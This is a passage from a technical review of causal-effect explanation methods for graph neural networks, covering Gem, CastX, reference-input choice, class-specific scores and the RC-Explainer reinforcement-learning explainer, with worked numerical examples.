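| Mutag, 15 | 66.3% | 67.1% | – |
| Mutag, 30 | 83.4% | 80.9% | – |
| NCI1, 15 | 56.9% | 59.3% | – |
| NCI1, 30 | 72.8% | 72.0% | – |

The advertised gain of up to 30% comes from the first row, where Gem's 93.4 is 30% more than PGExplainer's 71.9. Lin and colleagues say the gain is over GNNExplainer, but 93.4 is only 13% more than GNNExplainer's 82.4. On the molecules, Gem beat GNNExplainer in five of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On the mutagenic molecules alone, it beat both rivals at every size.

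The distilled subgraphs were much more accurate than the explainer trained on them. With 15 edges, they scored 90.7% on Mutag and 82.0% on NCI1, compared with 66.3% and 56.9% for the explainer on test molecules. Distilling 200 Mutag molecules took 18 seconds. The direct calculation therefore seems better for someone with one molecule to explain, and Lin and colleagues agree that the trained explainer is unnecessary when the true label is known. The trained explainer makes more sense for someone with millions of graphs.

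### What Granger causality contributes

Lin and colleagues derive their measure from Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 for time series. One variable Granger-causes another if all the available information predicts the second variable better than the same information without the first. Replacing "variable" with "edge" and "predicts better" with "has a lower loss" gives Gem's formula.

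Granger's definition is about prediction, so a variable can meet it without being a cause. Ice cream sales, for example, might help predict drownings without causing them. Leaving a variable out of the data only reduces the information forecasters use, which isn't an intervention. They would normally also refit their model to the remaining data.

Gem instead keeps the same network and deletes the edge from its input, so the change in loss is an effect of an intervention on that network. This deletion justifies the causal claim without any appeal to Granger causality. Gem does take from Granger causality the comparison of errors, which requires the true label, and this use of the label causes Gem's trouble with wrong predictions.

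Lin and colleagues warn that the concept is probabilistic, and that applying it directly to graphs may detect false causes because edges depend on one another. They address this with the rules about connectedness and repeated deletion. They also extend the idea to a whole subgraph, which in principle counts as the cause if the network gives the same probabilities for the subgraph as for the full graph. This condition depends on what the network predicts from the subgraph alone, whereas the score for each edge depends on what it predicts without that edge.

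### The gradient as a very small intervention

An intervention doesn't have to remove anything. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the gradient is what remains of an individual causal effect when the intervention becomes very small. Add a small amount ε to one input, divide the change in output by ε, and let ε shrink:

∂f/∂xᵢ = limit of [f(u₁, …, uᵢ + ε, …, uₙ) − f(u)] / ε as ε → 0

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000), where the output is 5,000. The gradient is 1,000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so x₁ seems 200 times as important, but they argue that x₂ contributes more. Larger interventions give several answers about the relative importance of the two inputs.

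| Comparison | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (5, 1000) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Output lost if this input falls to 1 | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Output lost if this input falls to 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Output gained if this input rises from 0 while the other is 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their objection holds if the control value is 1, but not if it is 0, so which input contributed more depends on the choice of control. The last two rows also show the opposite pattern from the nitro groups. Each nitro group has a large effect alone and a small one when others are present, while each factor of a product has no effect alone and accounts for the whole product when the others are present.

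Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass gives them for all inputs together. They are less natural for graphs, where a bond is either there or not. To get a gradient, an explainer has to treat the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous numbers and compute how the prediction would change if a bond were very slightly weaker. Wang and colleagues show a molecule for which one such method, SA, ranked a nitrogen–carbon bond first. On its own, that bond gave a much lower probability of "mutagenic" than a nitrogen–oxygen bond did. This shows that a gradient is a poor guide to what a bond can do alone. It doesn't prove that the gradient was wrong, since weakening a bond in a full molecule and keeping only that bond are different interventions.

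### Averaging over a dataset

Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention the individual causal effect mainly to argue for something else. They object that interactions between inputs can hide an input's real importance, and that most attribution methods score a feature differently depending on the values of the other features. They illustrate this with f(a, b) = ab and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (2, 2), the score for a is about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although a is 3 in both.

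They call this a bias, but for a single prediction it seems correct. Lowering a from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The effect of changing part of a particular input should depend on the rest of that input, just as the effect of deleting A depends on B.

Their preferred quantity, the average causal effect, removes this dependence:

average causal effect of do(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

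The first term is the mean output over the dataset with xᵢ set to α in every example. The baseline is the average of that mean over the range of xᵢ, with all values equally likely. A user who knows of a more meaningful control value can use that instead.

The average causal effect can differ greatly from the effect on an individual input. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the average causal effect of x₁ = 5 is (5 − the midpoint of x₁'s range) × the mean of x₂. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 10, this is zero because 5 is the midpoint. It stays zero even for an input where x₂ is 1,000 and setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output from 5,000 to 0.

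The invented molecule gives a similar contrast. If all eight versions are equally common, the mean output is about 0.91 with A and 0.58 without it, so the average effect of having A is 0.32. This average lies between A's insertion effect of 0.55 and its deletion effect of 0.10, and it isn't the effect of A in any single version. The average effect would be higher in a population where most molecules have only one nitro group.

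Computing the average directly means running the network on the whole dataset for every value α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a shortcut for networks with smooth functions:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H · Cov)

Here μ is the average input, with xᵢ replaced by α. H is the grid of second derivatives of f at μ. Cov measures how the inputs vary together, with the entries for xᵢ set to zero, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the product of H and Cov. The first term is the output at μ, and the second corrects for the curvature of f. The researchers calculate this for several values of α and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to read off the effect of any other value. A further approximation cut the time for each calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network that reads handwritten digits. The shortcut doesn't transfer easily to molecules, which differ in size and have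 no obvious average input.

In one test, they trained a network on sequences in which only the first three numbers indicated the class. The average causal effect gave these numbers scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while integrated gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. To see which method was right about the third number, the researchers replaced each of the three with random noise in a million test sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first number, 9 for the second and none for the third. The network had evidently learned to ignore the third number, as its average causal effect of zero suggested. But replacing the second number almost never changed a prediction, even though it had the largest average causal effect, so the size of that effect is an unreliable guide to how often replacing an input changes the prediction.

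A later paper, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), drops the assumption that inputs don't cause one another. It compares xᵢ with a fixed baseline value and splits the average effect into direct and indirect effects. In the earlier bank example, the direct effect of income is the change in output when income rises but savings stay at the level they would have at the baseline income. The indirect effect is the change when income stays at the baseline but savings rise to the level they would have at the higher income. The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the two, but under these definitions that is exact only if income and savings don't interact. For example, if the output is income × savings and both go from 1 to 2, the total effect is 3, while the direct and indirect effects are 1 each.

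### Averaging over variants of one graph

In medicine, a conditional average treatment effect is the average effect of a treatment over patients who resemble the one of interest. It lies between the effect on one patient and the average over the whole population. In CastX, Yu and colleagues adapt it to graphs. A molecule has no natural group of similar cases, so they make one by randomly adding and removing a few edges while preserving properties such as connectedness. They tried groups of up to 30 variants.

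CastX starts from the full graph and deletes one edge at a time. A second network chooses each edge, and learns from a reward that is higher when the deletion hardly changes the prediction on average across the variants. The reward is lower when the effect varies a lot between variants. It also goes up by 1 if the remaining graph still gives the right label, and down by 1 if it doesn't.

CastX then runs a permutation test on every edge. It computes a score for each variant with the edge and without it, and takes the difference between the two means. It then pools the scores and repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups. The p-value is the proportion of splits in which the difference between the group means is at least as large as the original difference. CastX keeps the edge if the p-value is below 0.1 and deletes it otherwise. In one molecule, successive deletions had p-values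 of 0.62, 0.78, 0.50 and 0.12, and the deletions stopped at an oxygen–nitrogen bond with a p-value of 0.076.

Averaging has an advantage when parts can replace each other. Suppose nitro group B survives in nine out of ten variants of the invented molecule, and C survives in all of them. Deleting A lowers the prediction by 0.10 where B is present and by 0.54 where it is missing, so the average is about 0.14. This average includes a little of A's effect without B, which a single deletion from the original molecule would miss.

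Yu and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. They write each output as g(S) + ε, where S is the pattern shared by the whole group and ε is specific to one graph. They claim that an intervention leaves g(S) unchanged, so an individual effect contains only noise, which averaging reduces. But deleting a bond from a nitro group can change the shared pattern, and these deletions matter most. If g(S) never changed, the average effect would shrink towards zero for every edge, including the important ones. They also show, correctly, that an average of several effects varies less than a single effect, but this makes the average better only when it is the quantity of interest.

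CastX deletes an edge when the test gives a high p-value, but a high p-value is only weak evidence that the edge has no effect. The shuffling ignores which two scores came from the same variant, so differences between variants can hide a small effect that appears in every variant. The user also influences which effects become significant by choosing how many variants to generate.

Yu and colleagues compared CastX with a version that used individual effects instead. For their main measure, they kept 10%, 20% and so on of the edges, recorded how often the network's prediction stayed the same, and averaged the results over these percentages.

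| Dataset | Accuracy, individual effects | Accuracy, averaged effects | Similarity between classes, individual effects | Similarity between classes, averaged effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Reddit discussions | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Objects in photographs | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The last two columns measure how similar the explanation for the predicted class is to the one for another class, so lower values are better. CastX's gain in accuracy is small, and its gain in distinguishing classes is larger. CastX was also more robust than the other methods when the researchers randomly added or removed 10% of the edges. This test somewhat favors CastX, because CastX builds its variants by adding and removing random edges.

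### A plot with the same initials

"ICE" can stand for individual causal effect, but in statistics it more often means individual conditional expectation, a plot that Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Lin and colleagues cite this paper for the "individual causal effect", and Yu and colleagues cite it for individual treatment effects. Wang and colleagues cite Pearl instead.

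An individual conditional expectation plot shows how a model's prediction for each case changes as one feature varies over its range and the case's other features stay fixed. Each case has its own curve. The mean of these curves is the partial dependence plot, which is an older tool.

The confusion is understandable because the curves contain most of the quantities above. The difference between two points on one curve is an individual causal effect on the prediction. Goldstein and colleagues also propose a centred version that subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point x*, so every height on the plot is an effect with x* as the control. Another version plots the slopes, which are gradients. The mean curve gives E[y | do(xᵢ = α)], from which Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract their baseline. "Conditional expectation" is an unfortunate name because the calculation sets the feature to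 a value rather than selecting the cases that have it.

The effect is one number for one pair of inputs, whereas the curve shows predictions for many values of one feature and doesn't designate any of them as the control. For an edge that is either present or absent, the curve has only two points.

The plots are good at showing what averages hide. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from the following rule, where all three features lie between −1 and 1:

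Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ (only if X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

X₂ affects Y with a slope of −5 in about half the cases and +5 in the others. The fitted model's individual curves rose or fell steeply, but their mean was almost flat, so X₂ seemed hardly to matter.

They found the same thing in data from a depression trial with 156 patients, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The mean curve showed no difference between the treatments, but for individual patients the model's predictions under the two treatments differed by up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale. The model mostly predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. These differences are individual causal effects on the prediction. Whether they are also effects on the patients depends on how well the model captured the response to treatment, and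 it explained only about 40% of the variation even in the data used to fit it.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) prove in *Causal Dependence Plots* that individual conditional expectation curves are identical to curves of the natural direct effect on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing one feature while its consequences keep their observed values. In their simulated example, higher parental income raises school funding, which raises graduates' salaries, but higher income lowers salaries when funding is held fixed. A plot that holds funding fixed can show only the direct effect of income on the model's prediction, which can differ from the direct effect on salaries. With funding fixed, the random forest trained on these data predicted higher salaries as income rose, the opposite of the rule that generated the data.

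## The uninformative reference input

A network can't run on an input with missing parts, so when an explainer removes a bond or a patch of pixels, it has to put something in its place. This replacement is the reference input. It can be an empty graph, a black image, an average value, or other content that is supposedly uninformative to the network.

### Control and filler

In an insertion effect the reference input does two jobs. It is the control, whose output the explainer subtracts, and it is also the filler that surrounds the part under study in the treated run. For a part S and a reference r:

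effect of S = f(S, with r everywhere else) − f(r)

The last term is the same for every part, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

effect of S₁ − effect of S₂ = f(S₁, with r elsewhere) − f(S₂, with r elsewhere)

Changing the control therefore shifts all the scores by the same amount without changing their order, but changing the filler affects each treated run separately and can change the order, as the invented molecule shows in both cases.

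| Filler around the part | Output on the control | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.30 (empty graph) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| nothing | 0.50 (an undecided network) | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| nothing | 0.74 (mean of all eight combinations) | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.42 |
| nitro group B | 0.85 (B alone) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| nitro group B | 0.30 (empty graph) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

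The empty graph scores 0.30, so it isn't neutral. If we measure from 0.50 instead, C changes from slightly helpful to harmful. An explainer that discards parts with negative effects would keep C under the first control and drop it under the next two, even though the ranking is the same in all three rows.

The last two rows suit someone who regards one nitro group as normal for this kind of molecule and wants to know what the rest adds. B now ranks below C whichever control we subtract, because inserting B into a graph that already has it changes nothing.

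A deletion effect is measured from the output on the full input, which is the same for every part. The reference only supplies the values that replace the deleted part, but those values can change how the parts rank.

### Empty graphs and lone nodes

An "empty" graph may have no nodes, or it may have all its nodes but no edges, in which case it still lists the molecule's atoms. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, removed edges from training graphs, trained new networks on what was left, and tested them on complete graphs. On MUTAG and a set of enzymes, the new networks were accurate even when trained with very few edges, which the researchers attribute to the isolated nodes keeping their features. On Reddit discussions and a synthetic dataset, where nodes have no features, discarding the isolated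 nodes made no significant difference. The experiment shows that a bare list of atoms is informative, but because it used new networks, it doesn't show whether any particular network uses that list. Running the network in question on the edgeless molecule would test this.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Should Graph Convolution Trust Neighbors?*, apply the same idea to single nodes. Their networks predict a paper's subject from its text and its citation links. For a paper with features x and neighbours N(x), the effect of the neighbours is

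effect = f(x, N(x)) − f(x, do(N = ∅))

where ∅ is the empty set. The paper keeps its own text in both runs. On three citation datasets, removing the neighbours lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 69.3% (Cora), from 72.6% to 66.5% (Citeseer) and from 79.8% to 75.9% (Pubmed). So the control is highly informative, and for this question it should be. Feng and colleagues want to know what the neighbours add to the text, and a control without the text would mix the two.

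The researchers use the answer to improve predictions. Some papers cite mostly work from other fields, and their neighbours mislead the network. A small second classifier takes the predictions made with and without neighbours and selects one, which raised accuracy to 82.3%, 73.7% and 81.0%. The gain was larger when they added misleading links to Citeseer, equal in number to half its original edges. Accuracy was then 64.2% with neighbours, 64.3% without them, and 68.6% with the second classifier.

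Feng and colleagues say that any subset of the neighbours could replace the empty set as the reference. They delete each edge with a probability of 0.15, repeat this 50 times, and record how much the effect varies. The original prediction is the same in all 50 comparisons, so the variation comes entirely from the reference. When they sorted 47,420 test papers into ten groups by this variation, accuracy fell as the variation rose. If an effect depends heavily on the reference, the prediction may therefore be unreliable, as well as the explanation.

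Even a missing edge can be represented by more than one reference. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, giving each a weight of one third. Deleting two of the edges gives the remaining message a weight of one, whereas replacing those two messages with zeros leaves its weight at one third. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) had already warned that zero may be a poor reference for graph networks because it disturbs the statistics of how many neighbours nodes have.

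*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* compares deleting edges with silencing their messages on nine datasets. The study ranked the edges of each graph once by each intervention, then removed the top-ranked edges, up to half of the total, and recorded how far the output fell under each intervention. For networks that simply add up messages, deletion and silencing gave the same outputs to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. The other two kinds of network gave 11 usable combinations of dataset and network. In 10 of them, how the two rankings compared depended on the intervention used for scoring, and in nine, each ranking did better under the intervention that had produced it.

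### Zeros, blurs and averages

The usual reference for images and tables of numbers is zero. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explainers, uses it by default because people typically consider it neutral. But what zero means depends on the encoding. Zero is black if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but a medium grey if a programmer first subtracts the average brightness.

An early criticism by Kindermans and colleagues, in 2017, concerned attributions that use a fixed reference such as zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that adding a constant to every input can change these attributions, even when the network is adjusted to keep all its outputs the same.

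A black reference also hides the effect of features that are already black. If a network recognises a cat by its black fur, replacing the fur with black pixels changes nothing, so the deletion effect is zero. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) credit Ancona and colleagues with the general point that the reference has to be a possible input value, so a placeholder for "missing" looks exactly like a real feature with that value.

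Blurring avoids the black patch, but it leaves the colours and rough layout, which may be all a network needs to recognise a beach. Random noise destroys more of the image but looks less like a photograph. In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues compared zeros, blurring, two kinds of noise, and whichever possible image is farthest from the input. According to Morasso and colleagues, none was best in that comparison.

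In text, a mask token is a symbol that marks a hidden word. It is a reasonable reference if the network was trained with it, and is otherwise close to meaningless. Even a network trained with mask tokens has usually learned to predict the hidden word from the surrounding words, which is different from behaving as if no word were there.

The training average is a more useful reference when the inputs are measurements, because people want to know how a case compares with a typical one. It works less well for features that are either present or absent, because an average could represent half a nitro group, which doesn't exist. Molecules of different sizes also have no obvious average. *GraphSVX* (2021) combines two references. It removes a node by isolating it, and gives average features to extra nodes that have to be in the graph but shouldn't affect the result.

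One can also average outputs instead of inputs. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) lists 26 explanation methods by how they remove features. Only three use a single fixed reference. Five retrain the model, and most of the rest average over many values.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' baseline, which treats all values in a feature's range as equally likely, belongs to this family. It gives a feature a score of zero if none of its values changes the average output, which is clearly a good property. But the baseline depends on the scale used for the feature. Suppose the output equals the dose of a drug, from 1 to 100 milligrams. If all doses are equally likely, the baseline is 50.5 and a dose of 30 has an effect of −20.5. If all values of the logarithm of the dose are equally likely, the baseline is about 21.5 and the same dose has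 an effect of about +8.5. Each feature also has its own baseline, so the baselines don't cancel when we compare features and can change their ranking.

### Undecided inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that a point on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class, would be an ideal baseline, but they don't use one. Morasso and colleagues use a boundary point as their reference, and want it to be within the range of the data and as close as possible to the input they are explaining.

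Their algorithm finds boundary points for networks with two classes. It starts from an example and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of whichever class currently has the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. On two synthetic datasets with two features each, the points it found lay on the boundary that an exact method had drawn.

Morasso and colleagues then computed integrated gradients for one input from two boundary points. The nearby point gave only positive scores, and the distant one gave both positive and negative scores because the path from it crossed the boundary again. They count this in favour of the nearby point. But the positive signs follow from the geometry of choosing the closest point, so they aren't independent evidence that the scores are right. The experiment also shows that two references can be equally neutral, judged by the network's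 output, and still give different explanations.

A probability of 0.5 doesn't mean that an input is uninformative, either. A molecule with strong evidence for both classes can lie on the decision boundary. The boundary point closest to an input also shares nearly everything with it, so comparing the two is useful for finding what would leave the network undecided, but reveals little about what the shared content contributes. For graphs, such a point may not exist. In the invented molecule, for example, none of the eight combinations has a probability between 0.32 and 0.85.

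### How much the choice changes

The choice of reference input can change which pixel has the larger effect, even when the network and the picture stay the same. Suppose a network outputs 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.9 are the brightnesses of two pixels. Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the output by 1.2, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9. With a grey of 0.5 instead, the drops are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second pixel has the larger effect.

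Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested the effect on a standard image network, ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods. They scored each method by replacing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the output fell, and they repeated this with 11 fillers, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed markedly with the filler, so somebody could pick a filler that favoured a particular method. A vision transformer gave equally unstable results. Insertion scores were steadier for ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues distrust them because most of each score came from images unlike the training data.

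They also argue that the problem exists for linear models. With zero as the filler, the best order depends on each pixel's value times its weight, but if the intervention adds random noise to the pixels, it depends on the weights alone. (Their proof puts the largest weights first. The noise is never negative, so adding it there raises the output, and the order should be reversed. The best order still differs between the two fillers.)

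These results concern rankings of explainers, but Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the explanations themselves also change with the reference. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from the study of convection whose states trace a butterfly shape with two lobes. The network's forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). With the average state as the reference, integrated gradients gave roughly symmetrical importance to the inputs on the two lobes. With an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe as the reference, importance was close to zero for nearby states and grew towards the right lobe. When they used a related method and drew the reference values from real states near the input, the explanations resembled a map of gradients, as expected when the intervention is small.

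### Whether any reference is neutral

No input is neutral for every network, if neutral means that the network gives both classes the same probability. For any input r, suppose a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. Adding a suitable constant to the network's final logit produces another network that gives one class a probability of 0.9 on r and still ranks all inputs in the same order.

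Real networks differ in the same way. Picard and colleagues gave a version of ResNet50 images made entirely of filler, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them. The network has to assign a class even to a grey square that looks empty to a person. Picard and colleagues therefore generate a separate reference for each network by searching for an image that makes every number entering its last layer zero. The references for nine networks looked very different from one another. By the researchers' measures, these references removed information better than the usual fillers and stayed closer to the training data.

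It still isn't neutral by their own standard, which requires nearly equal scores for every class. When the last layer receives only zeros, it outputs its built-in constants, which may favour one class, just as the empty molecule scores 0.30.

An easier approach is to check the network's prediction on a chosen reference. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecules, uses all zeros as its reference and justifies this on the grounds that each of its 14 networks predicts "no pattern" on it. This prediction is definite rather than undecided, but it suits networks whose task is to detect a pattern.

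Higgs and colleagues abandon the idea of a neutral reference. They write that "neither picture is wrong" about their two maps of the Lorenz system, because one shows why this forecast differs from the forecast for an average state and the other shows why it differs from the forecast for an extreme state. They advise choosing the reference to fit the scientific question, and reporting it. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2019 that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after someone specifies what the input should be instead. Holland made the same point about causes in general, and it seems right.

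The reply helps less when people have no particular alternative in mind. A user who asks why a network called a molecule mutagenic may not care about empty graphs or average molecules, but an explainer still has to choose a reference. Researchers could also try several references and publish the most attractive picture. The 2026 papers mostly recommend disclosing the choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist on the grounds that every attribution method makes assumptions, and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* adds that researchers should test other interventions when their question doesn't determine which one to use. For an individual causal effect, this takes a few more runs of the network. If nitro group A ranks first with every reasonable reference, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, readers need to know which reference makes it rank first.

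## Tying the effect to the predicted class, one edge at a time

The insertion and deletion effects on the invented molecule were differences in the probability of "mutagenic", the target class. A network with more classes returns more probabilities, and we have to choose which to subtract. Wang and colleagues object that the raw difference, Y(do(subgraph)) − Y(do(empty graph)), leaves the target prediction "untouched". The formula doesn't include the class being explained, so a subgraph can score well by moving the output in any direction.

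Suppose a network sorts pictures into streets, farms and forests, and it has classified one picture as a street. The network's input is a graph of the objects in the picture and the relations between them. The probabilities in this example are made up.

| Input | Street | Farm | Forest | Sum of all changes, ignoring signs | Change for "street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty graph | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – |
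| "car on road" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| "tree beside fence" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.30 |

The tree has the larger effect on the output as a whole, but it makes the prediction "street" less likely. An explainer that selected parts only by the size of their effect would still give the tree as the reason for that prediction.

The simplest fix is to subtract only the target class's probabilities, as in the last column. The objection disappears once Y stands for the probability of the target class, so it applies more to vague notation than to the effect itself. Wang and colleagues take a less direct approach, using information theory.

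### Deriving the class-specific score

They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(G; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | G)

H(Y) is the entropy of the class, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone sees the graph. H(Y | G) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Wang and colleagues put this quantity in place of the raw output and the target class in place of Y. Let S be the set of edges that the explainer has already chosen and e a candidate for the next one. The treatment is S with e added, and the control is S alone:

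effect of e given S
= I(S with e; target) − I(S; target)
= [H(target) − H(target | S with e)] − [H(target) − H(target | S)]
= H(target | S) − H(target | S with e)

The term H(target) cancels, which is convenient because estimating it would require many graphs. For the remaining uncertainty, Wang and colleagues use

H(target | S) = −p(target | full graph) × log p(target | S)

Substituting this into the last line of the derivation gives the final form:

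effect of e given S = p(target | full graph) × log [p(target | S with e) / p(target | S)]

The score is positive if adding e makes the target class more probable and negative if it makes that class less probable. In the street example, the car would get a positive score and the tree a negative one, so the repair works. The control for the first edge is the empty graph, and the control for each later edge is the set of edges chosen before it.

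### Whether this is mutual information

"Mutual information" is a misleading name for this score, which concerns one graph and one class and is negative whenever an edge lowers the target's probability. Mutual information averages over many possible graphs and classes and can never be negative.

The formula for H(target | S) is one term of a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one prediction matches another, rather than a conditional entropy. The full cross-entropy has a term for every class, but Wang and colleagues keep only the target's. With all the terms, the score would measure how much closer e brings the network's whole prediction to its prediction on the full graph.

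This matters when the network gives a subgraph a higher probability for the target class than it gives the full graph. Suppose the full molecule has a probability of 0.96, and adding an edge raises the subgraph's probability from 0.96 to 0.99. The edge scores about +0.03 with the single term, because the target class became more likely, but about −0.03 with the complete sum, because the prediction moved away from the original. The single term is therefore better for finding the strongest evidence for the class, and the complete sum for reproducing the network's actual output. "Weighted change in log-probability" would be a more accurate name for what Wang and colleagues compute.

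The derivation also does not affect which edge is best at a given step. The factor p(target | full graph) is the same for every edge in the graph, and p(target | S) is the same for every candidate at that step. The edge with the highest score is therefore the one whose addition gives the target class the highest probability, and subtracting ordinary probabilities would select the same edge.

The logarithm changes the sizes of the scores. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, because both double the probability. These sizes matter when people compare edges from different steps or train a program on the scores.

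### Credit depends on the order

In the invented molecule, the full graph's probability is 0.96, and adding the parts in the order A, B, C takes the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.30 to 0.85, 0.95 and 0.96. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

A: 0.96 × log(0.85 / 0.30) ≈ 1.00
B: 0.96 × log(0.95 / 0.85) ≈ 0.11
C: 0.96 × log(0.96 / 0.95) ≈ 0.01

Together they come to 1.12, which is also the score of the whole molecule against the empty graph, 0.96 × log(0.96 / 0.30). The two always match because the logarithm turns each ratio into a subtraction. The log of every intermediate probability is then added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the terms for the whole molecule and the empty graph.

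| Order of adding the parts | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| B, A, C | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| C, A, B | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.12 |

A and B are interchangeable in this network, yet whichever comes first gets about nine times as much credit as the other. They tie at the first step, so which one comes first may depend only on how a programmer numbered the bonds. B's score of 0.11 therefore means that B adds little once A is included, not that B is weak evidence. Shapley values, which average over all orders, would give the two groups equal credit.

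Wang and colleagues' real molecule shows a similar effect. Before weighting, the second nitrogen–oxygen bond scores log(0.95 / 0.72) ≈ 0.28, and the carbon–carbon bond added to a nitrogen–carbon bond scores log(0.35 / 0.31) ≈ 0.12. The differences in probability are 0.23 and 0.04. Taking logarithms reduces the nitrogen–oxygen bond's advantage from nearly sixfold to a little over twofold, because the carbon–carbon bond was added at a lower starting probability.

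Wang and colleagues describe the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds as a "coalition", meaning edges that work together. The figures show that the second bond adds something to the first, but not that the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. The empty graph's probability was probably below 0.49, since even a nitrogen–carbon bond gave only 0.31. If so, the first bond added more than the 0.23 that the second did, and the pair would be an example of diminishing returns, like A and B.

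### Causal screening

An explainer could look for the best explanatory subgraph by scoring every possible set of K edges. A molecule with 31 bonds, about the average in the dataset that Wang and colleagues use, has 31,465 sets of four. The number grows rapidly with graph size, and a score for a whole set doesn't show which of its edges matter most.

Causal screening instead builds the subgraph one edge at a time:

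1. Start with no edges.
2. Run the network once for each remaining edge, with that edge added to the ones already chosen.
3. Keep the edge with the largest effect.
4. Repeat until the subgraph has K edges.

For a graph with n edges, this takes n runs at the first step, n − 1 at the second and so on, so choosing the top K edges takes K(2n − K + 1)/2 runs. Finding the top four of the 31 bonds takes 118 runs, and ranking all 31 takes 496. For a discussion network with 595 edges, choosing the top 60 takes 33,930 runs, and ranking them all takes 177,310.

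Screening takes much less computation than trying every set, but it can miss the best one. Suppose edges X and Y together raise a probability from 0.30 to 0.90 but do nothing separately, while an unrelated edge Z raises it to 0.40 by itself. Screening picks Z first. If it can choose only two edges, and neither X nor Y adds anything to Z, it ends with a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.90. Screening accounts for how a candidate interacts with edges already in the subgraph, but the subgraph is empty at the first step. This weakens the claim that screening finds coalitions, since the purest coalitions are those whose members have no effect alone.

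Wang and colleagues also criticize exhaustive screening for being slow on large graphs and for missing patterns that many graphs share, because it starts over for each graph.

### RC-Explainer

Their solution, RC-Explainer (Reinforced Causal Explainer), learns to predict the result of screening. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that earn high rewards. The state is the subgraph built so far, and each action adds one of the remaining edges. The reward is the edge's class-specific effect, plus 1 if the network predicts the target class from the new subgraph and minus 1 if it doesn't.

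In the invented molecule, choosing A first gives a reward of 1.00 + 1 = 2.00. Choosing C first gives 0.06 − 1 = −0.94, because the network still predicts "not mutagenic" from C alone. After A is chosen, adding B gives 1.11 and adding C gives 1.01. Once the subgraph produces the right label, the bonus makes up most of the reward, so a useful edge gets only slightly more than a useless one. This may explain Wang and colleagues' observation that RC-Explainer picks edges more or less at random after it has found the most influential ones.

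A second network, the policy network, chooses the edges. Its own graph network takes the full graph as input and produces a list of numbers for each node. For every candidate edge, the policy network combines the numbers for the edge's two endpoints with any features of the edge itself, then combines the result with a summary of the current subgraph. A small component specific to the target class turns this into a score. The policy network then converts the scores of all the candidates into probabilities and samples the next edge from them.

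During training, the explained network stays fixed and supplies the rewards. The usual way to train a network is to follow gradients from the final result back to the parameters, but drawing an edge at random blocks them. Wang and colleagues therefore use a method called REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy network to increase the average value of

reward × log(probability of the chosen edge)

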